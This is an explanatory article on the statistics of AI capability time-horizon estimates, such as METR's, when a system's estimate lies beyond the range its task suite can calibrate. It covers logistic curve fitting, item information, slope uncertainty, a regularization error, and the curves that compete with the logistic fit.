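# Statistical inference when a capability estimate lies beyond the test's calibrated range

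## What it means for a capability estimate to lie beyond the test's range

To estimate how capable an AI system is, evaluators give it tasks of known difficulty, record which ones it completes, and fit a curve to the results. The estimate is the difficulty at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Results from tasks near that difficulty constrain the estimate, but if the test has few or no such tasks, the estimate depends mostly on the shape of curve the evaluator assumed. Statisticians call this extrapolation. Educational testers have long faced it when pupils answer every question correctly, and toxicologists when they estimate the effects of doses far smaller than any they can usefully test on animals.

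On 8 May 2026, METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It posted a notice with the result: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The technology news site The Decoder reported that only five of the suite's 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or longer. METR described the Mythos figure as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks."

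### From task results to a time horizon

The hours in that notice are hours of human work. METR's suite consists mainly of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task (an "item" in testing terms) comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, with examples ranging from a three-second item (pick the shell script out of four file names) through a nine-minute one (fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation) to an eight-hour one (make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster).

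METR pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The logarithm of that human time is the item's difficulty, so going from two hours to four is the same step as going from four to eight. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The curve fit still treats every human time as exactly known. This matters, because when ErnestScribbler (2026) also took the failed human attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the horizons were 28 to 47% longer.

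To test a model, METR connects it to software that lets it run commands and use tools, and starts six independent runs on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR scores each run as a success or a failure, using a pass mark of roughly human performance for tasks with graded scores.

METR then fits the success curve, the predicted chance of success as a function of difficulty, for one system at a time:

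$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-b\,(a-d)\big)}$$

Here *d* is the item's difficulty, *a* is the system's ability and *b* is the slope, which sets how fast the chance of success falls as items get harder. When *d* equals *a*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so ability is the difficulty at which the system should succeed half the time. Converting it from a logarithm back to hours gives the 50% time horizon. The fitted values of *a* and *b* are those that make the recorded successes and failures most probable, with less weight given to tasks from a large family of similar ones.

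The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Setting *p* = 0.8 puts the difficulty ln(4)/*b* below the ability. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of human time. A hypothetical system with this slope and a 50% horizon of four hours would complete about 77% of one-hour tasks, 35% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 48 minutes.

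A four-hour horizon at 50% means that a system succeeds, on average, on half of the tasks that take people four hours. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. Because the 50% is an average over tasks, the chance of success on a particular task may be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian build this averaging into their definition. Their success curve at human time *t* is the average success rate over all tasks of that length in some population of tasks, and the horizon is the length at which the curve passes through the chosen rate. The horizon therefore depends on the population. In a note on the limits of the method, METR reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for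 computer use that depends on vision than for software work.

### The same equation in other fields

METR adopted a curve that was already used in other fields. The same equation is at the core of item response theory, the methods educational testers use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from answers. In ordinary logistic regression, it is written as log(*p*/(1−*p*)) = α − β log(*t*). Matching terms gives β = *b* and α = *ab*, so the ability is the intercept divided by the slope. Toxicologists and pharmacologists use the curve in dose-response studies, where they give groups of subjects increasing doses, record how many respond, and report the dose at which half of them do.

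In the dose-response version, the counterpart of a response is a failure rather than a success, because failures become more common as difficulty rises, just as responses become more common as the dose rises.

| Term used here | Time horizon | Item response theory | Logistic regression | Dose-response work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Logarithm of human time | Item difficulty | Predictor | Logarithm of dose |
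| Success | Agent completes the task | Correct answer | Outcome coded 1 | Subject does not respond |
| Ability | Logarithm of the 50% horizon | Person's ability | Intercept ÷ slope | Logarithm of the median effective dose (ED50) |
| Slope | Agent's slope | Discrimination | Coefficient, sign reversed | Slope of the dose-response curve |
| Difficulty at 99% success | Logarithm of the 99% horizon | No standard name | Predictor value at *p* = 0.99 | Logarithm of the dose at which 1% respond |

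METR's model is close enough to item response theory that methods carry over, but it differs in two ways. The usual two-parameter model in item response theory gives each *item* its own slope, while METR gives each *agent* one. Item response theory also normally learns the difficulties from the answers themselves, so one system's score can depend on how the others did. METR instead takes difficulty from human times, which lets it place a 100-hour task on the scale before any AI has attempted it. This assumes that human time is a good guide to what AI systems find hard. Nguyen and Fithian contrast this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also rests on item response theory but has no human scale. It can merge many benchmarks into one number, but that number is harder to interpret.

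### Three ways to run out of data

According to Kwa and colleagues, establishing that a system's 50% horizon is about *t* minutes requires many tasks of about that length on which the system succeeds about half the time. The test's calibrated range is the span of difficulties that has enough such tasks with well-established human completion times. An estimate can fall outside this range in three ways that call for different treatment.

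In the mildest case, the estimate falls where the test has few items. Some tasks still lie above the estimate and the system fails a number of them, so there is evidence on both sides, but very little on the upper side. For example, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra works at METR but still declined to take the 12 hours literally. The interval extends a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and a factor of 5.5 above it, about what one would expect from a test with fewer items towards the top. METR's intervals had historically extended about a factor of two in each direction.

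If a system succeeds on more than half of even the longest tasks, its estimate lies beyond the hardest item. Suppose the longest tasks take humans 16 hours and the system completes 70% of them. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the curve reaches 50% at about 43 hours. With a slope of 1.0 it reaches 50% at 29 hours, and with a slope of 0.4 at 70 hours. Results on shorter tasks help estimate the slope, but only over the range of lengths those tasks cover. The evaluator assumes that success keeps falling at the same rate beyond 16 hours, and no result in the test could contradict that assumption.

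Far beyond the test's longest task, the quantity being estimated becomes vague, as does the estimate. A larger sample of the same tasks would not fix this second problem. A horizon is defined relative to a population of tasks, and nobody has settled what the population of months-long tasks is. METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none, and concedes that nothing in its suite would settle the question.

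A perfect score is even worse, because the data then set no upper limit on ability. Under the success curve, higher ability makes success on every item more probable, so if the system solved every item, the best-fitting ability is infinite. For example, on a test of ten independent 16-hour tasks, a system with a horizon of exactly 16 hours would solve all ten about once in a thousand attempts. A system with a 95% chance on each task would do so about 60% of the time, and one with a 99.9% chance about 99% of the time. A perfect score is therefore good evidence against the weakest system, but it does very little to distinguish the two stronger ones, whose horizons could be far apart.

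METR encountered the reverse case, a score of zero, early on. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, failed everything in the two suites of longer tasks that METR started from, whose shortest items take people about a minute. METR could tell only that GPT-3's ability was below some level. It then wrote 66 new items lasting from one to thirty seconds. GPT-3 solved 65% of them, so METR could locate its ability between the tasks it solved and those it failed. One-second tasks are easy to write, but today the shortage is of long tasks.

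### High reliability runs short at the easy end

A test can also lack data on tasks that the system finds easy. Many uses of AI need success rates far above 50%, so a 99% horizon would often be more useful than a 50% one. On the curve, the 99% horizon lies ln(99)/*b* below the ability. With a slope of 0.6, that is 7.7 doublings, or a factor of about 200, so the invented system with a four-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of a little over a minute.

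The formula can produce that figure, but checking it would take a different kind of test. METR estimates that this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. At a true failure rate of 1%, an evaluator who runs 300 tasks should expect only three failures, which is already a small number from which to estimate a rate. The tasks also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them are broken, no system can score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon comes out as zero.

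For these reasons, METR publishes no 99% horizons. The 80% horizons it does publish are more reliable, but they are not independent measurements either. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so whatever changes the fit at the hard end also changes it at the easy end. If a new model does better on very long tasks and the same on short ones, the fitted slope becomes shallower, and the model's 80% horizon can go down.

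### Why safety decisions meet this problem

Kwa and colleagues note that many leading AI developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities. A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger safeguards are required. A threshold that every system passed years ago would be of little use, so thresholds are generally set near or above what the newest systems can do, where tests have the fewest tasks.

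Data on long tasks are thin largely because human attempts take so much time. The human attempts behind the original paper totaled 2,529 hours. Four attempts at a single task of one working month, or 167 hours, would add more than a quarter of that, and on long tasks more than half of the attempts often fail. Kwa and colleagues chose the one-month horizon as a landmark for economic reasons, including that new employees begin to produce value after about a month. They added that they could not rule out that a system at that level could cause catastrophic harm, even at 50% reliability. One month of work is ten times the length at which METR's notice begins to apply.

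METR has since added much longer tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say in the second half of the title that measurement is becoming more difficult.

Some thresholds do not translate into a horizon. Anthropic has one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It is met, roughly, when overall progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. The company said in a securities filing in autumn 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. There is similar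 uncertainty about single models. Summarising its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. It was more confident that the model was a substantial step above an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, a judgement based mainly on one demanding task and on what Anthropic's staff had told it.

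## Finding where the calibrated range ends

METR posted its 16-hour notice on the same day as the first result that needed it. An evaluator can find such a limit much earlier from the list of items, before anyone takes the test, because the precision with which a test measures a given ability depends on the difficulties of its items and on the slope (Partchev, 2004, *A visual guide to item response theory*). The evaluator counts the items at each difficulty, the independent groups of items, and the items whose difficulty somebody has measured, and then calculates the precision, using a provisional slope that earlier systems can supply.

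### Three counts

Difficulty is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the bands used to count tasks should cover equal ratios of time, such as 15 minutes to one hour, one hour to four, and four to sixteen. A suite's total size is a poor guide to the number of tasks in any one band. METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 66 of them are single steps that take people seconds, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that starts at about a minute, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. None takes longer than 30 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous suite of 170. The top band, which starts at 16 hours, has only five tasks by The Decoder's count and covers less than one doubling.

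A calibrated range can also have gaps. Kwa and colleagues point out one between their tasks of a few seconds and their tasks of a few minutes, which limits how well they can estimate a system's time horizon if it falls there. Leading systems now all have longer horizons, so the gap matters only for the early part of the trend.

The next thing to count is families, which are groups of similar tasks, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 crossword. A system that can do one can probably do the other, so the second result adds less information than the first. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families among the 228 tasks, and the largest has 20 members. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 20 counts as much as about 4.5 unrelated tasks.

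That rule is a compromise between counting tasks and counting families. If results within a family of *n* tasks had a correlation of *r*, the family would count as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent tasks. The square root matches this formula when *r* = 0.33 for a family of four and when *r* = 0.18 for a family of twenty, so no single correlation justifies the square root for every family size.

Family labels also miss some correlations between tasks. When METR recalculated its horizons without the 34 publicly available tasks, most systems moved by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced nearly all of that drop to RE-Bench. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of its attempts, whereas the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0 to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR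 thought the scores looked legitimate because RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 does unusually well. Each of these tasks appears, from its name, to be in its own family, so a count of families treats them as separate pieces of evidence, even though for Opus 4.6 they were closer to a single piece.

The last count leaves out items whose difficulty is a guess. In the original suite, people had successfully completed and timed 148 of 169 tasks. The share without usable timings has since risen to 29%, and the shortage is worst among the longest tasks. METR has human timings for five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with six of 14 in the original suite.

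How much this matters depends on how accurate the estimates are. METR compared repeated timings of the same task, and compared experts' estimates with later timings. About 80% of single timings fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. Under METR's noise model, the average of four successful timings would fall within a factor of about 1.6 about 80% of the time. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore easily be a four-hour task, which would not belong in the top band. Such errors also affect the curve fit by shifting the fitted horizon. RE-Bench differs in that its eight-hour length is a design choice. People worked for about eight hours, and their average score became the pass mark.

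### How much one item contributes

Counting puts each item inside a band or outside it. Information is a more gradual measure, and it takes the slope into account. For an item that a system either passes or fails, Newsom (2025) gives it as the squared rate at which the chance of success changes with ability, divided by the variance of the result:

$$I = \frac{(dp/da)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The numerator measures how strongly the success rate responds to ability, and the denominator measures how much luck there is in one result. On the success curve, the rate of change *dp/da* is *b p*(1 − *p*). Substituting it gives

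$$I = \frac{b^2p^2(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = b^2\,p(1-p)$$

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half, which happens when the item's difficulty equals the system's ability. Partchev sums the items' values to get the test's information and takes one over its square root as the standard error of the ability estimate. Summing them requires that the results be independent once ability is fixed. In *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, Baker (2001) gives an example of a test that measures a range of abilities with some precision and notes that outside that range the information "decreases rapidly".

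For items much easier than the system's ability, information falls exponentially, in proportion to the chance of failure, which is close to exp(−*b*(*a* − *d*)). With a slope of 0.5 per doubling of task length, each additional doubling between the item and the system's ability removes about 40% of the remaining information.

With this slope, a system with a 64-hour horizon should solve 58.9 of sixty 15-minute tasks on average, and a system with a 128-hour horizon should solve 59.3. Luck alone moves the score by about one task either way, so the evaluator has almost no chance of telling the two apart. On sixty 64-hour tasks, the same doubling of the horizon would raise the expected score from 30 to 37, while luck would typically move it by about four.

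The 66 shortest tasks make up 29% of METR's suite. For a system with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, they would together contribute about a fifth as much information as one 16-hour task, even if all 66 took people 15 seconds. But an unexpected failure on one of these easy tasks can still distort the fitted curve.

### An invented test of 150 tasks

As an example, a small test has 60 tasks of 15 minutes, 50 of one hour, 30 of four hours and 10 of 16 hours. The tasks are independent of each other, their stated lengths are exact, and each system attempts each task once. The slope is 0.5 per doubling of task length. Measuring difficulty in doublings from one hour puts the four groups at −2, 0, 2 and 4, a 4-hour system at 2 and a 64-hour system at 6.

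*W* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all items. The test's information is *b*²*W*, and if the slope is known, the standard error is 1/(*b*√*W*). The table shows each task group's rounded contribution to *W*.

| Task length | Tasks | Success rate, 4-hour system | Contribution to *W* | Success rate, 64-hour system | Contribution to *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 60 | 88% | 6.3 | 98% | 1.1 |
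| 1 hour | 50 | 73% | 9.8 | 95% | 2.3 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 50% | 7.5 | 88% | 3.1 |
| 16 hours | 10 | 27% | 2.0 | 73% | 2.0 |
| All | 150 | | 25.6 | | 8.4 |

The standard error for the 4-hour system is 1/(0.5 × √25.6), or 0.40 doublings, a factor of 1.3 in hours. For the 64-hour system, it is 0.69 doublings, a factor of 1.6.

That is suspiciously good for a system whose horizon is four times as long as the longest task. It comes from treating the slope as known. If the evaluator knows how fast success falls with difficulty, a success rate of 88% on four-hour tasks fixes the distance to the 50% point, even though no task is near that point. This assumption is often fair in educational testing because, as Partchev explains, testers estimate the questions' slopes beforehand by giving the questions to many people. METR's slope describes the agent, so the evaluator doesn't know it in advance and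 has to estimate it from the same 150 results as the ability.

### When the slope has to come from the same results

Each item has the weight *w* = *p*(1 − *p*), so *W* is the sum of the weights. The items' weighted mean difficulty and *S*, the weighted spread of their difficulties around that mean, describe where the informative items lie.

$$\bar d = \frac{\sum w\,d}{W}, \qquad S = \sum w\,(d-\bar d)^2$$

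On the log-odds scale the success curve is a straight line, *b*(*a* − *d*). It can also be written as *h* − *b*(*d* − *d̄*), where *h* = *b*(*a* − *d̄*) is the height of the line at the weighted mean difficulty. The advantage of this form is that, in a reasonably large test, the errors in *h* and in *b* are nearly uncorrelated, with variances of 1/*W* and 1/*S*. Ability is *d̄* + *h*/*b*, so small errors δ*h* and δ*b* shift it by

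$$\delta a = \frac{1}{b}\big[\delta h-(a-\bar d)\,\delta b\big]$$

and the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a)=\frac{1}{b^2}\left[\frac{1}{W}+\frac{(a-\bar d)^2}{S}\right]$$

The 1/*W* part is the earlier variance, which assumed a known slope. The other part, the slope term, is new. It grows with the square of the distance between the system's ability and the middle of the informative items, because a small error in a line's tilt moves the line only slightly near the middle of the data but a lot far from it.

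For the 4-hour system, the weighted mean difficulty is 0.40 (79 minutes), the system is 1.60 doublings above it, and *S* is 82.5. The variance is 4 × (0.039 + 0.031) = 0.28, and the standard error rises from 0.40 to 0.53. For the 64-hour system, the mean is 1.43 (2.7 hours), the system is 4.57 doublings above it, and *S* drops to 31.1 because nearly every item has lost weight. The variance is 4 × (0.119 + 0.672) = 3.16, and the standard error is 1.78 doublings, a factor of 3.4 in hours.

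| True horizon | *W* | Standard error, slope known | Standard error, slope estimated | Slope term's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 31.2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2% |
| 4 hours | 25.6 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 44% |
| 16 hours | 16.4 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 72% |
| 64 hours | 8.4 | 0.69 | 1.78 | 85% |
| 256 hours | 3.7 | 1.04 | 3.58 | 92% |

The slope term becomes the larger part once the distance exceeds √(*S*/*W*), the weighted standard deviation of the difficulties. In this test that happens at a horizon of about five hours, well below the length of the longest tasks.

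Single results show the same weakness. Suppose the 64-hour system's results match its curve exactly, so that the fit returns 64 hours. One more success among the ten 16-hour tasks would raise the estimate to about 155 hours, and one fewer would lower it to about 36. With the slope fixed at 0.5, the extra success would raise it only to 76. (The lopsided response is also a warning that a symmetrical interval built from the standard error will not do here.)

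### The complaint about fourteen tasks

In late 2025, critics of the time horizon pointed out that that year's leading systems had horizons between one and four hours, a range that included only 14 of the tasks then in METR's suite. They thought this was far too few to support the conclusions people were drawing about the pace of AI progress.

The complaint is partly right. If the assumed curve is roughly correct, those 14 tasks did not determine the estimates alone. At a slope of 0.6, a task four times shorter or longer than the horizon still carries 71% as much information as one at the horizon, and a task sixteen times shorter or longer carries 31%. Most of the suite's tasks between ten minutes and eight hours long therefore contributed to the estimates. But an evaluator who wanted to check the curve in that range, instead of assuming it, had only the 14 tasks to use. Even if they were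 all independent, the success rate measured on them would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which is too large to rule out much.

METR's revision of the suite in January 2026 is a better test of the complaint. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of OpenAI's o3 rose by 29%. The horizon of a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell by 57%. The move to new testing software accounted for only a small part of these changes, so the estimates did depend heavily on which tasks were in the suite. Most of the new estimates still fell inside the confidence intervals that METR had already published. GPT-5's old interval, for example, ran from 68 to 281 minutes. Readers could see this uncertainty in the intervals, but people tended to quote the plotted points.

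Adding more long tasks also narrowed the intervals for the highest estimates. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times.

### Six attempts at one task are not six tasks

METR's six attempts at every task do not appear to provide six times as much data as one attempt. Nguyen and Fithian checked how often all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome. This happened 83% of the time in METR's data, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and the success curve were right.

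This is what we would expect if tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for AI systems. The curve predicts success from length alone, but a system tends to either succeed at a particular two-hour task every time or fail every time, so a second attempt mostly repeats the first result. More attempts give a better estimate of the system's success rate on that one task, but the horizon depends on the average over all tasks of that length, so the evaluator needs more tasks to estimate it.

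By a rough calculation, extra attempts at the same task add little information. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of ρ, then *m* attempts give as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) attempts at separate tasks. In METR's GPT-5 example, only a third of the tasks gave mixed results. If the system solved those half the time, ρ is two thirds, and six attempts at one task are equivalent to 1.4 attempts at separate tasks. Sixty runs on ten tasks would then give about as much information as single runs on 14 tasks, and even unlimited runs on the ten tasks would give no more than single runs on 15. Treating the sixty runs as independent would make the reported standard error about half as large as it should be.

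Another possible explanation for the agreement is that runs launched together share something, such as a fault in the testing software. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, compared pairs of runs that METR had started at around the same time with pairs from different batches. Across all systems in the current suite, the pooled extra correlation within batches was −0.04, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.09. This fits the simpler explanation that tasks differ, but it is weak evidence because, in simulations, Zhao's test detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

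METR's fit avoids the worst of the problem by averaging the attempts at each task into one success rate, so a task with eight attempts counts no more than a task with four. Nguyen and Fithian include the correlation in one of their models, which gives additional runs less weight. The problem does not arise in the invented test, because each system attempts each task once and *p*(1 − *p*) already includes the differences among tasks of the same length.

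### Declaring a limit

Precision declines smoothly, so none of these calculations produces a point at which a test stops working. Somebody has to choose a cutoff, preferably before the new system's results are in. Several workable methods exist, and they give quite different answers.

The easiest rule is to require a minimum number of tasks in each band of difficulty. If the minimum is 20 tasks per factor-of-four band, the invented test's calibrated range ends with its four-hour tasks, and if it is ten, the range ends at 16 hours. METR's 16-hour limit looks like a judgement of this kind, since five tasks lie at or above it. If METR applied the same tolerance to human-timed tasks only, its limit would be eight hours. The required number is arbitrary. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten independent tasks, 10 points with 25 tasks, and 5 points with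 100. How much precision is enough depends on what the estimate is for. The width of the band is also arbitrary, and a wide enough band will always contain the required number of tasks.

An evaluator can instead set a maximum standard error, for example one doubling. The invented test reaches that limit at a horizon of about 19 hours if the slope has to be estimated, and at about 225 hours if it is known. In this example, the choice of one doubling matters much less than the assumption about the slope, and an evaluator without good evidence for a shared slope should use the 19-hour figure. Adding short tasks can also reduce the standard error at long horizons, even though it doesn't extend the test's range. Another sixty 15-minute tasks would cut the standard error for a 64-hour system from 1.78 to 1.66 doublings, because they help to estimate the slope and the formula assumes that success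 falls at the same rate from 15 minutes to 64 hours.

The point where the slope term makes up half of the variance, which is five hours in the invented test, is more useful as an early warning than as a limit. Beyond it, most of the uncertainty comes from projecting a slope, but there may still be plenty of tasks on both sides of the estimate. The choice of half as the threshold is arbitrary.

The easiest rule to explain to a non-statistician is that the test has reached its limit when one more success on its longest tasks would more than double the estimate. In the invented test, a 16-hour system is within the limit, because one more success raises its estimate by 40%, but a 64-hour system is beyond it. The factor of two is a judgment call. A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as one success, which could be on an attempt, a task, a family, or a set of tasks that draw on the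 same skill. Opus 4.6's scores on RE-Bench suggest that the answer can differ between systems.

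## Fitting the curve and testing what the estimate depends on

On a test with few hard tasks, failing an easy task can raise a system's estimated time horizon. On the invented test of 150 tasks, a system with a 64-hour time horizon gets an estimate of 64 hours if its results match its success curve exactly. If one of its successes on a 15-minute task is changed to a failure, the refitted estimate rises to about 116 hours, even though its results on long tasks are the same.

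This happens because the same straight line, on the log-odds scale, has to fit the easy tasks and the hard ones. An extra failure at the easy end pulls that end of the line down. The slope becomes shallower, and a shallower line reaches 50% at a greater task length. If *W*, *S* and *d̄* are again the items' total weight, weighted spread and weighted mean difficulty, one extra failure on an item of difficulty *dᵢ* shifts the ability estimate by roughly

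$$\delta a \approx \frac{1}{b}\left[\frac{(a-\bar d)(\bar d-d_i)}{S}-\frac{1}{W}\right]$$

The 1/*W* part is the ordinary effect of a failure, which lowers the whole line and the estimate with it. The other part, the tilt, raises the estimate when the item is easier than the weighted mean and the system's ability is above it. The tilt grows as either one moves farther from the mean. For the 64-hour system, the tilt is larger than the ordinary effect for every task shorter than about an hour and a half, so failing one of those tasks raises the estimate.

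For a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the same extra failure on a 15-minute task raises that horizon to about 18 hours and lowers the 80% horizon from 2 hours 20 minutes to 2 hours 11 minutes. It barely changes the 50% horizon of a 4-hour system.

### Twelve hours or nine for Claude Opus 4.6

In a research note for METR in March 2026, the statistician Alexander Barry showed the same effect in real results. Barry took Claude Opus 4.6's record, changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, and refitted the curve. Although the altered record is strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.4 per doubling of task length to about 0.65.

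AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and the logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. Suppose a curve gives a system a 99.9% chance on each of ten very short tasks, and the system fails one. That record is 39 times as probable under a curve that gives 90% instead. Errors on long tasks reduce the probability of the results much less. If a curve gives 30% on each of ten long tasks and the system solves five, that record is only 2.4 times as probable under a curve that gives 50%. A curve fitted to maximise the probability of all the results will therefore have a fairly large error on the long tasks if that avoids a small one on the short tasks.

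More long tasks would limit this, because their results would constrain the long-task end of the fitted line. Barry found that changing the results on short tasks substantially lowered the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

Leaving out the 66 tasks that take people seconds changed horizons by less than 10%. This suggests that the failures that most influenced Opus 4.6's estimate were on tasks that take people minutes, which an evaluator would be more reluctant to discard.

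### The penalty that METR removed

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program had a mistake that flattened every curve slightly. The program was supposed to find the ability and slope that maximise the log-likelihood *L*, the logarithm of the probability of the recorded results. It maximised this instead:

$$C\,L - b^2, \qquad C = 10$$

Statisticians call this kind of penalty regularization. Subtracting the square of the slope favors slopes near zero, so the slope the program fitted was a little shallower than the results supported.

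A penalty on the slope flattens the line by tilting it around the middle of the informative items, where its height stays nearly unchanged. This moves the 50% point further from the middle, so the horizon goes up for a strong system, whose 50% point lies to the right, and down for a weak system, whose 50% point lies to the left. In the invented test, a slope 10% too shallow would turn a horizon of 64 hours into 91, 16 hours into 20, and one hour into one hour and one minute. The penalty also has more influence on strong systems because their results contain less information about the slope.

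METR's correction followed this pattern. It reduced recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier systems' less. It generally raised 80% horizons, which the penalty had pushed down, with larger increases for earlier systems. The current program still includes the penalty but sets *C* to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. Evaluators sometimes add a penalty on purpose, for instance to get a finite estimate from a perfect score. They need to check which way it moves the estimate.

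### Other curves for the same results

Barry then fitted about a dozen alternatives to the logistic curve, most of them chosen to be less sensitive to surprising failures on easy tasks.

| Alternative | What changes | Effect of an unexpected easy failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared slope | All systems get one common slope | Cannot flatten one system's curve alone |
| Reliability ceiling | Every predicted success rate is multiplied by 0.995 | Costs less, since no task has a predicted failure rate below 0.5% |
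| Ceiling with correlated attempts | Attempts at one task share a success rate that varies around the curve | Costs less again, since repeated failures on one task count partly as one |
| Cauchy curve | *p* = ½ + arctan(*x*)/π, where *x* is the scaled distance between ability and difficulty | Costs much less, since predicted failure shrinks slowly as tasks get easier |
| Weibull curve | *p* = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), from studies of survival times | About the same as with the logistic curve |
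| Least squares | The fit minimises squared errors in success rates | Has a limited cost, however confident the prediction |
| Local regression, splines, step-like fits, rolling averages | No fixed formula for the curve | Mostly affects the curve at nearby task lengths |

For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. Estimates for other systems generally varied less. Compared with METR's figures, most alternatives lowered recent systems' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizons, by up to 100%. One would expect both of these systematic shifts if the standard fit makes the slope too shallow.

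To compare the methods, Barry refitted each system's curve with one task family left out at a time, predicted the system's success rates on that family, and scored the predictions against the real results. Barry left out whole families because single tasks would have been too easy to predict from the rest of their family. The shared slope did best on both squared error and likelihood. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic versions did almost as well.

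The idea for the shared slope came from the regularization mistake. There might be a good reason to pull every slope towards the average, though there is none for pulling them towards zero. Barry found that predictions kept improving as the pull towards the average got stronger, and in the limit this makes all the slopes equal. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with twelve measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope beat METR's method on eleven.

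This is decent evidence for a shared slope in the middle of the range, but much weaker evidence for a system at the edge, where an error in the slope matters most. In the invented test, a 64-hour system with a true slope of 0.4 would get an estimate of only about 32 hours if the evaluator imposed a slope of 0.5. Opus 4.6 was a system of this kind, with a fitted slope shallower than the roughly 0.6 that was usual in METR's original paper. The shared slope corrects its estimate if a few odd failures on short tasks had flattened its curve, but makes it look weaker than it is if its success really does fall more slowly with task length.

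Local regression and other methods without a formula follow the results closely where there are results, which makes them good for checking a curve, but they do not give a trustworthy 50% point beyond the last task. In January 2026 METR wrote that a spline, a flexible curve built from joined pieces, would suit its data better than the logistic curve if the spline were constrained to fall as task length increased. METR said it had not switched partly because it wanted its methods to be easy to understand.

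### A good fit inside the range

The invented test shows that a good fit provides little evidence about longer tasks. Suppose an evaluator knows that a system succeeds on 98.2% of 15-minute tasks and 73.1% of 16-hour tasks, and draws three curves through both points. The curves are a logistic, a Weibull, and a probit, which uses the normal distribution.

| | Weibull | Logistic | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
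| Expected successes on 50 one-hour tasks | 47.7 | 47.6 | 47.3 |
| Expected successes on 30 four-hour tasks | 26.6 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| 50% horizon | 51 hours | 64 hours | 90 hours |
| Success rate on one-month (167-hour) tasks | 21% | 33% | 41% |

Between the two known points, the curves always differ by less than one task. The evaluator would need well over a thousand four-hour tasks to distinguish the Weibull curve from the probit curve there with reasonable confidence. At one month, the chance of success is twice as high under one curve as under the other. No method of scoring predictions inside the range can show which curve is right at one month, because the curves make practically the same predictions inside the range.

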